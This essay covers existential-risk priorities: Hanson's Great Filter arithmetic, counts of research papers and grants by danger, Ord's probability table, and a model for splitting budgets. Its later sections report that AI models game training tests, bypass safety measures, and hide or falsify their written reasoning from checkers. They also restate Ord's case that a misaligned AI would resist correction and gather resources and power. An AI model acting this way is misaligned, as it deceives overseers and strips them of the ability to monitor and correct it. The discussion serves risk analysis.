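# How attention is divided among existential risks, and whether AI can explain the Great Filter

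## Existential risks, the silent sky and the Great Filter

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in much the same way in *Existential Risks* (2002) and distinguished existential risks from worldwide disasters that people could recover from, such as a world war fought with conventional weapons. Global catastrophic risk is a wider term for a risk of death or serious harm to a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers.

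Asteroids provide an example of each. One about a kilometre across strikes Earth roughly every 100,000 years. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, estimate that it could kill perhaps a quarter of the world's population as ecosystems and food chains collapsed, which makes it a global catastrophic risk. An asteroid ten times as wide, like the one that probably killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, strikes roughly once in 100 million years. It might leave nobody alive, which would make it also an existential risk. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also includes disasters that permanently reduce humanity's prospects, even if they kill nobody.

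Reducing these risks takes researchers and money, and both are scarce. Bostrom argued that markets tend to supply too little of this work because everyone benefits when a risk of extinction falls, including people who paid nothing towards reducing it. Researchers and funders therefore have to choose among AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards. Ordinary experience is a poor guide to that choice, because people learned to manage influenza and car accidents by living through many of them, and no one would survive human extinction to learn from it.

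People who choose which existential risks to focus on defend their choice in three main ways. An inside-view argument starts from how a particular danger would work. Bostrom, for example, imagined a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A track-record argument starts from how often similar forecasts have come true or similar dangers have struck. If an object ten kilometres wide hits Earth once every 100 million years on average, the chance of such an impact in the next century is about one in a million. A filter argument, the least familiar of the three, starts from the absence of visible alien civilisations. In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that this absence may be a reason to fear nuclear war or ecological collapse more than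 we otherwise would.

### Hanson's argument

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch where all the aliens were, a puzzle now called the Fermi paradox. Hanson later turned it into a question about humanity's own prospects.

He began with biology. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and a few members of a species are enough to settle a new one even if the rest stay put. He saw a similar pattern in human history, as when imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time and competing peoples in Europe explored instead. So if travel between the stars becomes feasible, some of our descendants will probably attempt it, however many would rather stay at home. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, likewise pointed out that a single expansionist civilisation could fill the galaxy, whatever the others preferred.

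Spreading across the galaxy would not take long by astronomical standards. Bostrom had in mind self-replicating probes, which mine a planet or asteroid for material to build copies of themselves and send the copies onward. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. At a tenth of the speed of light, such probes could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years, including stops for copying. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they might need twenty million. Both times are short compared with the billions of years by which some planets are older than Earth.

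Hanson also assumed that we would notice colonisation. Colonists would rearrange what they found, for instance by putting so many solar collectors around a star that its light changed, and nobody has done this sort of thing to Jupiter, the Sun or the asteroid belt. Physical processes that don't involve life also explain more distant stars and galaxies quite well. In 1998 this argument rested mostly on the general success of astronomy. Astronomers have since looked directly for the infrared waste heat that any large-scale use of starlight must give off. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, treated all the mid-infrared light from each of 19,617 galaxies as possible waste heat. Even with this generous assumption, a civilisation in the typical galaxy could be using no more than 2 or 3% of the starlight of a galaxy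 like ours.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that Huang and colleagues excluded every galaxy with the infrared colours of a starburst or an active black hole, since a heavily settled galaxy could have those colours too. Their own search covers only 129 galaxies, but it models the stars, dust and central black hole of each. Adding waste heat to the model did not improve the fit to any galaxy's light. In our own galaxy, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe two dim stars with a suspicious excess of infrared, and found that the excess came from galaxies behind them.

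If life tends to spread and nothing looks settled, then at least one step between dead matter and a spreading civilisation must be very improbable. Hanson listed nine, without meaning the list to be complete:

1. a suitable star system, with organic chemicals in it
2. something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. many-celled life
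7. animals with big brains that use tools
8. humanity's present stage
9. a "colonization explosion"

The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes it so improbable that lifeless matter will complete every step on this list. It may be one step or the combined effect of several. Experts have a plausible story for nearly every step. Biologists can explain how cells became complex without relying on extraordinary luck, and engineers can sketch the spacecraft. Hanson concluded that at least one of these stories has to be wrong.

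### The arithmetic

Bostrom estimated that the observable universe has about 100 billion galaxies with about 100 billion stars each, or about 10²² stars in total. If x is the chance that any one star gives rise to a visible expansion, the expected number of expansions is 10²² × x. If x were 10⁻²¹, the expected number would be ten, and the probability of finding none would be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. If x were 10⁻²², the expected number would be one, and the probability of finding none would be about 37%, so an empty sky would be unsurprising. Since we see none, x is probably below 10⁻²², give or take a small factor.

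The factor comes from a statistical rule of thumb that after N trials without a success, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success is about 3/N. Applying this rule to their galaxies, Huang and colleagues concluded that at most about one in 6,500 could contain a very large user of starlight. With 100 billion stars to a galaxy, that is roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per star, or one in a million billion, a far weaker limit than 10⁻²². The difference of seven powers of ten comes from Hanson's assumption that a successful expansion would cross the gaps between galaxies at close to the speed of light, so that one starting almost anywhere in the part of the past visible to us would have arrived by now. The weaker limit is the appropriate one for anyone who doubts that such journeys are possible.

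Wilman and colleagues report that some critics see nothing to explain, because the search for life has barely begun. That is a fair objection where microbes or radio signals are concerned, but it has less force against the ninth step, since a colonisation explosion would have changed how whole galaxies look. Wilman and colleagues also question Hanson's list, on the grounds that it simply follows Earth's history and that life elsewhere may take branches which never lead to space travel. They may well be right, but those branches would then be part of the filter, because they too divert living planets from the ninth step.

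### Behind us or ahead of us

A filter is early if its improbable steps come before humanity's present stage, and late if they come after it. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, express this difference in symbols. N is the number of planets that could support life, p is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation at our level, and q is the chance that such a civilisation later becomes visible across the universe. The expected number of visible civilisations is Npq, and since we see none, Npq is probably not much more than 1.

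With N at around 10²², the product pq can be at most about 10⁻²², but this doesn't fix p or q individually. If p is 10⁻²², then q may be close to 1 and humanity's prospects may be excellent. If p is as high as one in a million, q can be no more than about 10⁻¹⁶, and humanity will almost certainly never spread through space. That need not mean extinction, because civilisations might last for ages without spreading. Hanson doubted that they would all do so. Nearly every civilisation would have to lose interest in growth, and he thought proponents of this explanation had given no reason to expect that.

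He guessed that most of the filter lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, the part of the list we understand least. He offered a sample breakdown, which Wilman and colleagues restate as eleven factors of one in a hundred, or 10⁻²² in total. Nine are for biological steps, one is for a suitable planetary system, and one is for a civilisation not destroying itself. So even in a breakdown that puts nearly all of the filter behind us, he tentatively gave a civilisation at our stage a 1% chance of not destroying itself.

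Bostrom argued that a late filter could account for most of the Great Filter only if it stopped virtually every civilisation that reaches our stage. A danger can have a good chance of destroying humanity and still fail this test. A collapse that only delays a civilisation by a thousand years, like the fall of Rome, would not count. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are also poor candidates, since some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological disaster, but even this would account for just six of the twenty-two powers of ten. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) notes that the puzzle would hardly shrink if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves. Bostrom thought the most likely late filter was a technology that nearly every advanced civilisation discovers and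 that nearly always ruins its discoverers. He did not say which technology, although his list of existential risks includes superintelligent AI with destructive goals.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

The easier the steps behind us were, the harder the ones ahead must be. Hanson and Bostrom therefore hoped that the search for alien life would fail, a conclusion most people find perverse. If life arose on Mars independently of life on Earth, then it began twice around one star, and presumably millions of times in the galaxy. The origin of life could no longer be the great obstacle, and more of the improbability would have to come from later steps. Fossils of many-celled creatures would be worse news, and a vertebrate skeleton much worse, because each would rule out more of the past steps as the great obstacle. But Hanson noted that we would learn very little if life had started on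 one of the two planets and travelled to the other.

Nobody knows yet whether Mars ever had life. NASA JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025) describes a sample from an ancient riverbed as the mission's best candidate for traces of microbes. Inyama's *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (2026) reports that ordinary chemistry could also explain the organic molecules there, and that only samples brought back to Earth can settle the question.

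How bad the news would be is a matter of likelihood ratios. To get one, take the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true and divide it by the probability of the same evidence if the rival hypothesis is true. Then multiply the odds you held beforehand by the result:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose you start out thinking a late filter and an early filter are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that samples returned from Mars have a 40% chance of showing independent life if the filter is late and a 10% chance if it is early. Finding such life would multiply the odds of a late filter by 40/10, making them 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Finding none would multiply the odds by 60/90, making them 2 to 3 and lowering the probability from 50% to 40%. On these numbers, finding no life would be good news, but it would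 shift the probability by only 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for the bad news of finding life.

Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. Bostrom argued that the existence of intelligent life on Earth is evidence of this kind, because whether such life is common or extremely rare, everyone who asks about it lives on a planet where it arose. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some situations contain no one to observe them. Verendel and Häggström followed Bostrom but called the matter unsettled.

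They also tested the bad-news claim with a full calculation. They split p into the chance r that life begins at all and the chance s that it then reaches our level, and asked how finding primitive life on one planet changes the expected value of q. When they treated r, s and q as unrelated, the discovery lowered q, as Hanson and Bostrom had said. This held both when they spread their initial belief evenly between 0 and 1 and when they gave much more weight to tiny values. At the opposite extreme, they made the three chances equal, as they might be if some universes are suited to complexity at every level and others at none. The discovery then raised q, because life on Mars would be a sign that we live in a universe suited to complexity.

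Verendel and Häggström found that last assumption too extreme, and it does look strained for Mars, since how readily RNA forms has no obvious bearing on whether a civilisation survives its own weapons. Still, the bad news depends on treating the two questions as unrelated, and nobody can test whether they are with only one inhabited planet to study.

Even if the filter is late, a silent sky also doesn't show which danger it is. It could be a war, a pathogen, a machine or something nobody has thought of. Anyone deciding where to commit a career or a budget is left with two questions. Do researchers and funders divide their attention sensibly among the existential risks? And can AI be the Great Filter, if an AI that destroyed its makers might then spread through space in their place?

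## Where research and money go: papers and grants counted

People have counted papers and added up grants to try to find out how researchers and funders divide their attention among existential risks. Knowing this helps in judging whether they divide it sensibly.

In 2013, Bostrom published an early count of the academic papers that a large database listed on various subjects. He found far more on dung beetles than on human extinction. This supported his complaint that academics neglected extinction, but it is a rough measure. A climate scientist who models the smoke from burning cities, or an epidemiologist who studies a lethal strain of influenza, may never use the word "extinction". A single total also can't show how the people who do study extinction split their time between AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

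### Counting papers by their references

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) carried out the first systematic count in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work, for documents containing the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". The search covered titles and abstracts, and full texts where OpenAlex had them, and returned 3,437 documents.

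Many of these were unrelated to human survival, since "existential risk" can also mean a threat to one patient's life or to a single industry. To sort the documents by subject, the team compared their reference lists, a method called bibliographic coupling. Two documents that cite many of the same works are probably on the same subject, even if they use different words.

Nearly everyone in a field cites certain famous works, so having one of those in common is only weak evidence of a common subject. The team therefore gave each shared reference a weight of 1/c, where c is the number of times the whole collection cites it:

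link strength between two documents = sum of 1/c over all the references they share

Suppose 200 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. Sharing that citation adds 1/200 to the strength of the link between any two of them. If two of them are also the only documents that cite a study of crop failures, their link gains another 1/2, which is a hundred times as much.

A program called VOSviewer then divided the documents into clusters, groups of documents more strongly linked to each other than chance would produce. The team discarded clusters of five documents or fewer and any document with little or no connection to the rest, which removed roughly half of the collection.

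Each of the nine authors looked through the titles and abstracts and independently wrote a short description of every cluster. They dropped eight clusters that most of them thought irrelevant, and later three small ones that held very few relevant documents. That left ten clusters and 1,105 documents. They also checked the unconnected documents by hand in case the program had excluded something important, and recovered several, including Bailey's 2023 proposal that technology such as AI is the Great Filter.

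### What the papers are about

The field has grown quickly, from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI usually accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, with climate change a close second. Pandemics, new biotechnologies and the food supply after a global disaster each have a cluster too. The other five clusters cover topics that span these dangers, including the field's founding texts, governance, risk management, how people reason about risk, and transhumanism, a movement that hopes to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds through technology. AI appears in nearly all of them.

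Nuclear war has no cluster, although fear of nuclear weapons did more than anything else to start people thinking about human extinction. Asteroids and ecosystem collapse hardly appear either, and the team found no document that examined war between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. They could understand the shortage of work on asteroids, because a large impact is unlikely soon, but found the shortage on ecosystems more surprising.

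Nuclear war seems to get more attention from diplomats than from researchers. Jehn and colleagues cite a study by Boyd and Wilson (2020) of the United Nations digital library, in which 69% of all mentions of existential hazards concerned nuclear war. In the research papers, the subject is too rare to form a group. The library includes documents from the Cold War, so the 69% figure doesn't necessarily reflect what diplomats worry about today.

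Attention can also shift quickly. In 2020 the number of new documents dipped, although scientific output as a whole did not fall. Only the pandemics cluster grew. The most likely explanation is that researchers switched from other dangers to COVID-19. The field is small enough for such shifts to show in the counts. Authors in the United States and Britain write about 60% of the publications, and a few institutes employ many of the most productive authors. In the food cluster, a small group of authors wrote most of the documents.

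### What the search could not find

The count covers only people who use the field's own vocabulary. Specialists have studied nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half a century before Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk", and have had little reason to adopt it. Climate scientists have simulated the cold that would follow a nuclear war, and others have used the results to estimate how badly harvests would fail. The count omits most of this work, as well as a study that Jehn himself led on growing seaweed as food after a nuclear war, because it contains neither phrase.

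The missing cluster therefore shows that experts on nuclear war and experts on existential risk rarely cite the same works, not that nuclear war lacks researchers. The same caution applies to the climate change cluster, which mostly contains people from the existential-risk field writing about the climate and few of the climate scientists who study extreme warming.

The search also misses a lot of work on AI, so AI's share isn't necessarily too high. Researchers who study how to make advanced AI safe often publish on internet forums and blogs, which OpenAlex doesn't cover. Jehn and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to collect this research, which found that only a small fraction had appeared in ordinary academic outlets. The figure of a quarter fairly describes the academic literature labelled as existential-risk research, but because the search misses work on AI and on other dangers,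 it is a poor guide to how many people work on each.

The other difficulty is age. The data stop in July 2024, and spending on AI safety has increased several times over since then.

### Philanthropy

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in 2025. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures for its grants:

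| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

The AI column covers technical research, security, and efforts to bring more people into the field. Biosecurity means reducing the danger from natural and engineered pandemics. In both complete years, AI received five to six times as much money as biosecurity, and both budgets roughly doubled from the first to the second. So at Coefficient, at least, the growth of AI safety hasn't come at the expense of work on pandemics. The announcement includes no figure for nuclear war.

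Coefficient recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will study how to keep AI systems pursuing the goals their makers intend. That is about as much as all of Coefficient's biosecurity grants in 2026 up to that point.

Existential risk is only part of what Coefficient Giving supports. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts its total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion, so about a third went to AI safety and about 6% to biosecurity. For 2026, Coefficient Giving has raised its commitment to $1 billion for the global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, about the same as it expects to spend on AI safety.

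The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is much smaller and concentrates more on AI. In 2025 twelve advisers estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn specified how much to defer to each adviser, and software combined the answers. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts the resulting grants at $34.33 million, though more than a quarter of that depended on other donors giving matching sums.

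Of the money given to the 89 recipients, about $29.4 million, or 86%, went to those whose recent work was on AI, and about $2.6 million, or a little over 7%, to those working on biosecurity. Some recipients do several kinds of work, so AI's share could be between 82% and 89%. Most of the remainder went to causes such as forecasting and longevity. All other catastrophic risks together received between $30,000 and $292,000. The lower figure is a single grant to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The largest grant on the list, to a group that forecasts the development of AI, was 68 times the size of ALLFED's.

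The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million for 2026 and to announce all the results by the end of November. About a tenth of the money was for a separate round on climate change. The organisers added this round, along with rounds on animal welfare and human enhancement, to support causes that earlier rounds had rarely funded. The climate round was open to clean energy, carbon capture and many other kinds of work, so even large grants would add little to research on climate change as an existential risk.

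Smaller donors have often given through pooled funds, in which specialists choose the grants. Two of the best known, the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund, are closing. The Long-Term Future Fund invited applications on nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, but its managers acknowledged that they rarely supported anything outside AI and biosecurity. In *Closing the LTFF*, they explain that they are stepping back, and that they chose to close the fund because donors had trusted them personally to spend the money as intended. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, began work in August 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* states that, for now, the new fund will support work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI. Giving What We Can intends to give away the Risks and Resilience Fund's remaining balance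 in a last round in late 2026, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026).

The other closure is Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which had granted more than $3.5 million since 2022. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had relied on both funds and looked for replacements. It approached eight candidates, and the only one ready for assessment in 2026 was a fund for nuclear weapons policy. If that fund passes, some small donors who used to fund mostly AI safety will fund arms control.

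Much less philanthropic money goes to reducing nuclear risk. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a 2024 summary of conversations with senior people in the field, guessed that the total was perhaps $30 million. Coefficient alone gave more than five times as much to AI safety that year. Several foundations have since begun to pool their money in the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, whose members include Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and Carnegie Corporation of New York. The consortium's first open call drew nearly 500 applications, of which 12 received a total of $5.44 million, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* values the promising proposals at over $68 million, so the grants covered about 8% of that sum. A second call followed in May 2026.

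Sorting grants by danger has also become harder because so much work now involves AI. Founders Pledge describes its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund as covering all hazards. The fund made ten grants in 2025, worth $1.68 million in total. Seven concerned AI, including one that added AI to a course for arms control negotiators. The other three were mainly about nuclear weapons and came to $690,000. Classifying the negotiators' course under nuclear war would change the split, and budgets are so small that a few such decisions can noticeably affect the totals.

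AI's share of the money is much larger than its quarter of the papers, partly because the count of papers ended before the recent surge in grants. Higher costs probably contribute too. Coefficient encourages the groups it supports to budget for more computing power and competitive salaries, neither of which a philosopher writing about extinction needs.

### Governments and companies

These figures cover only philanthropy. Governments spend far more than any of these donors on public health, clean energy and nuclear inspections. They do so mostly for ordinary reasons, such as preventing illness or supplying electricity, and there is no agreed way to decide how much of this spending counts as protection against extinction. But any reasonable method would count far more spending on climate change and pandemics than on AI safety.

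Public money for AI safety is modest. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a grant programme to protect infrastructure and public services from AI failures. AISI's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* reports more than 300 applications and 20 awards of up to £200,000 each, so the awards total at most £4 million. Founders Pledge describes the American, British and European offices that test advanced AI as small teams that need outside experts even for their basic duties.

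Company spending is harder to assess. The leading AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a joint fund for independent safety research in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts it at just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists, including Tallinn. The developers also employ their own safety researchers, and the size of the joint fund doesn't show how much they spend on them. Climate change comes first among companies as well if one counts commercial investment in solar panels, batteries and similar products.

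AI can therefore rank first among philanthropists and low among governments without either group being wrong, because donors often look for work that nobody else will pay for. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, says that AI safety suits philanthropy because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves.

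Stock market flotations planned by Anthropic and OpenAI could soon create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to an estimate cited by Smith. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would be giving about $37 billion annually, roughly twenty times what Coefficient expected to give to all causes in 2026. Much of this money would belong to people who made their fortunes in AI. Nobody knows yet whether they will favour AI safety even more strongly than present donors do, or give enough to support everything else as well.

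### The quarrel over AI's share

ALLFED is the best-known example of a group losing out on funding. It studies catastrophes that would block sunlight, such as a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, and foods people could still produce afterwards, including protein from microbes and leaves. In 2025 it made an emergency appeal for $800,000 to avoid deep cuts to its programmes. People connected with ALLFED say the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has had to shrink too, and that several other organisations have survived by shifting almost entirely to work on AI.

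They accept that AI may be dangerous, but they worry that if an AI disaster has not happened in five years, most of the groups that understand the other dangers will have disappeared. The count of papers gives this some support, because a small group of authors writes most of the work on food and resilience. The loss of one institute could wipe out much of a research area, and training replacements would take years.

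These critics have jobs at stake, and two of the nine researchers who wrote the Jehn study work at ALLFED. But Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and the researchers ask for more work on the subjects they found neglected in their count, above all nuclear war, without asking for less on AI.

Coefficient Giving justifies its priorities largely by their urgency. Its staff think that AI capable of transforming society could arrive within a few years, and that grantees can do more with money received now than in two years' time. The organisation expects to keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones, and names a shortage of staff as the main limit on its work.

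*Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* prompted a similar exchange in 2024, when a reader asked why Open Philanthropy didn't simply double the money for nuclear security, which it could easily afford. One reply was that AI and engineered pandemics were probably still more pressing. Another was that a small grant in an unfamiliar area takes up time that staff could spend on a much larger grant in an area they know. The second reply is a reasonable explanation for not hiring a team to look for nuclear projects, but it is less convincing now that a consortium with its own specialists has more than $60 million of promising proposals it could not fund. A donor could cover all of them with about 6% of what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety this year, and would need very little staff time. The proposals may still be worth less than the AI projects that would lose the money, and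 the consortium's enthusiasm isn't enough to show otherwise.

A simple model shows how far apart the two sides have to be. Suppose that every time spending on a danger doubles, the danger falls by the same percentage of its original size, and that this percentage is the same for AI as for nuclear war. An extra dollar then does good in proportion to the size of the danger divided by the money already going to it:

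value of the next dollar ∝ size of the danger ÷ current spending

If nuclear philanthropy is still about $30 million a year, Coefficient's $1 billion for AI safety is about 33 times as much. On these assumptions, the next dollar should go to AI only if AI is more than 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Some published risk estimates put the gap that wide. But the model counts only philanthropists' money, and most of the money for arms control comes from governments. Including government money would reduce the value of an extra dollar for nuclear work, so that dollar could be better spent on AI even if AI were much less than 33 times as dangerous.

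## Ranking risks by their mechanisms: Toby Ord's estimates

Whether a donor's next dollar should go toward preventing an AI catastrophe or a nuclear war depends largely on how much more dangerous AI is. The best-known estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the ratio at 100 to 1. In *The Precipice* (2020), he considered how each known danger could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and estimated the probability that it would do so within the next hundred years.

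| Danger | Chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers created by people | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
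| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 |

Misaligned AI, which Ord calls "unaligned", is AI that pursues goals its makers would reject. If the dangers are independent, the estimates in the separate rows combine to about 18%, close to Ord's total of 1 in 6. Almost all of this risk comes from human activity.

Ord asked readers not to take the numbers as objective or precise, since he meant them only to give the right order of magnitude. An early commentary, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, adds that people could still anchor on them too strongly.

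### How the three dangers would work

Ord's argument that AI is an existential risk starts from how humans came to dominate other animals through intelligence, creativity and an unusual ability to cooperate. If researchers build a machine that surpasses people in almost every domain, people will lose that advantage, and without a very good plan they should expect to lose control of their future.

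Such a machine might work against its makers if its goals differed from theirs. In 2020 a leading approach to building advanced AI was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Nobody knew how to write human values into the reward. A capable system pursuing a faulty reward would have reason to stop people from correcting it, because it would collect less of the original reward after the correction. It would also have reason to acquire money, computers and human helpers, which are useful for almost any goal. Ord thought it could get them, given that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each started with one person's power and gained a large share of the world's. Even if humanity survived, a permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe.

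Ord broke the 10% down in a 2020 interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century. For the overall risk to be 10%, the chance of disaster if they do must be about 20%.

Among pandemic risks, Ord worries most about biotechnology over the next century. Some researchers make pathogens deadlier or more contagious to study them. In 2012, for example, the virologist Ron Fouchier reported adapting H5N1 bird flu until it passed between ferrets through the air. Such a pathogen could escape by accident, or someone could release it on purpose. New techniques also become cheaper and easier within a few years, and as more people learn to use them, the chance grows that one of these people wants to cause mass death. Groups with that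 aim have existed, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

Ord's nuclear estimate of 1 in 1,000 is low for a different reason. He knows of no scientifically established way for an all-out war with today's arsenals to kill everyone, and no convincing account of how it would end civilisation for good, though he doesn't regard nuclear war as unlikely. His estimate therefore has to cover effects that scientists have missed and arsenals larger than today's.

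In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed four of his estimates. He judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the worst emissions scenario no longer looked realistic. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the approaching end of the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction. He gave no new numbers. He had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed that much.

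The rounding matters for budgets because it can change the ratio between two risks by a factor of ten. A figure rounded to the nearest factor of ten can be about three times too high or too low. If the AI and nuclear figures are off by that much in opposite directions, a ratio of 100 to 1 could really be 10 to 1 or 1,000 to 1.

### The case for AI risk in 2026

In 2024 Ord found some reassurance in the kind of AI that companies were building. Language models learn from human writing, so their training data includes a great deal about human values, and the difficulty is getting them to act on those values. They also don't pursue goals of their own unless developers turn them into agents. Ord suspected that their abilities might level off near those of the best humans, because they imitate human writing, unless someone found a new approach. Progress might slow down even if someone did.

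Developers found one by adding reinforcement learning to language models, and progress has not slowed. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with an index that combines many benchmarks. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and saw nothing that would prevent further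 acceleration over the next year.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Most of the tasks had clear answers, which much real work lacks. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how far it supports the conclusion.

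Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically sped up progress, at roughly twice the best rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it might soon meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

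The evidence on control is less precise and more worrying. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, written for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates.

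Two of the problems match steps in Ord's argument. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models have become better at scoring highly in ways their trainers did not intend, including by bypassing safety measures. Researchers used to catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning that models wrote before acting. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it.

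These accounts are anonymous, come without published test results, and are from people who may be more alarmed than colleagues who didn't talk to a journalist. Cheating on a test is also much less serious than seizing power. But the employees have seen models that outsiders haven't, and their accounts weaken the hope that developers would notice bad goals in time. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

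Ord's breakdown gives a rough idea of how this evidence could change the 10% estimate. The rapid progress mainly affects the first factor, the chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century. Raising that from 50% to 90% would raise the total to 18%. The trouble with control affects the second factor. Doubling that as well, from 20% to 40%, would raise the total to 36%. Ord has not endorsed either figure, and a decision by the companies or by governments to slow down would lower both factors.

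### From probabilities to budgets

To turn the table of probabilities into a budget, we can again assume that each doubling of spending on a danger removes the same fraction of it, because donors fund the best projects first.

Let p be the danger at its present level of spending, s₀, and let f be the fraction of p that each doubling removes. When spending reaches s, it has doubled log₂(s/s₀) times, so

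remaining danger = p × [1 − f × log₂(s/s₀)]

The slope of this curve shows how much good one extra dollar does:

reduction per extra dollar = f × p ÷ (s × ln 2)

If the last dollar spent on AI achieved more than the last dollar spent on pandemics, the donor could do better by moving a dollar from pandemics to AI. The best budget is therefore one where the last dollar achieves the same everywhere. If f is also the same everywhere, then f and ln 2 cancel out, and p/s has to be equal for every danger. In other words, spending should be proportional to probability:

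share of the budget = p ÷ the sum of all the p's

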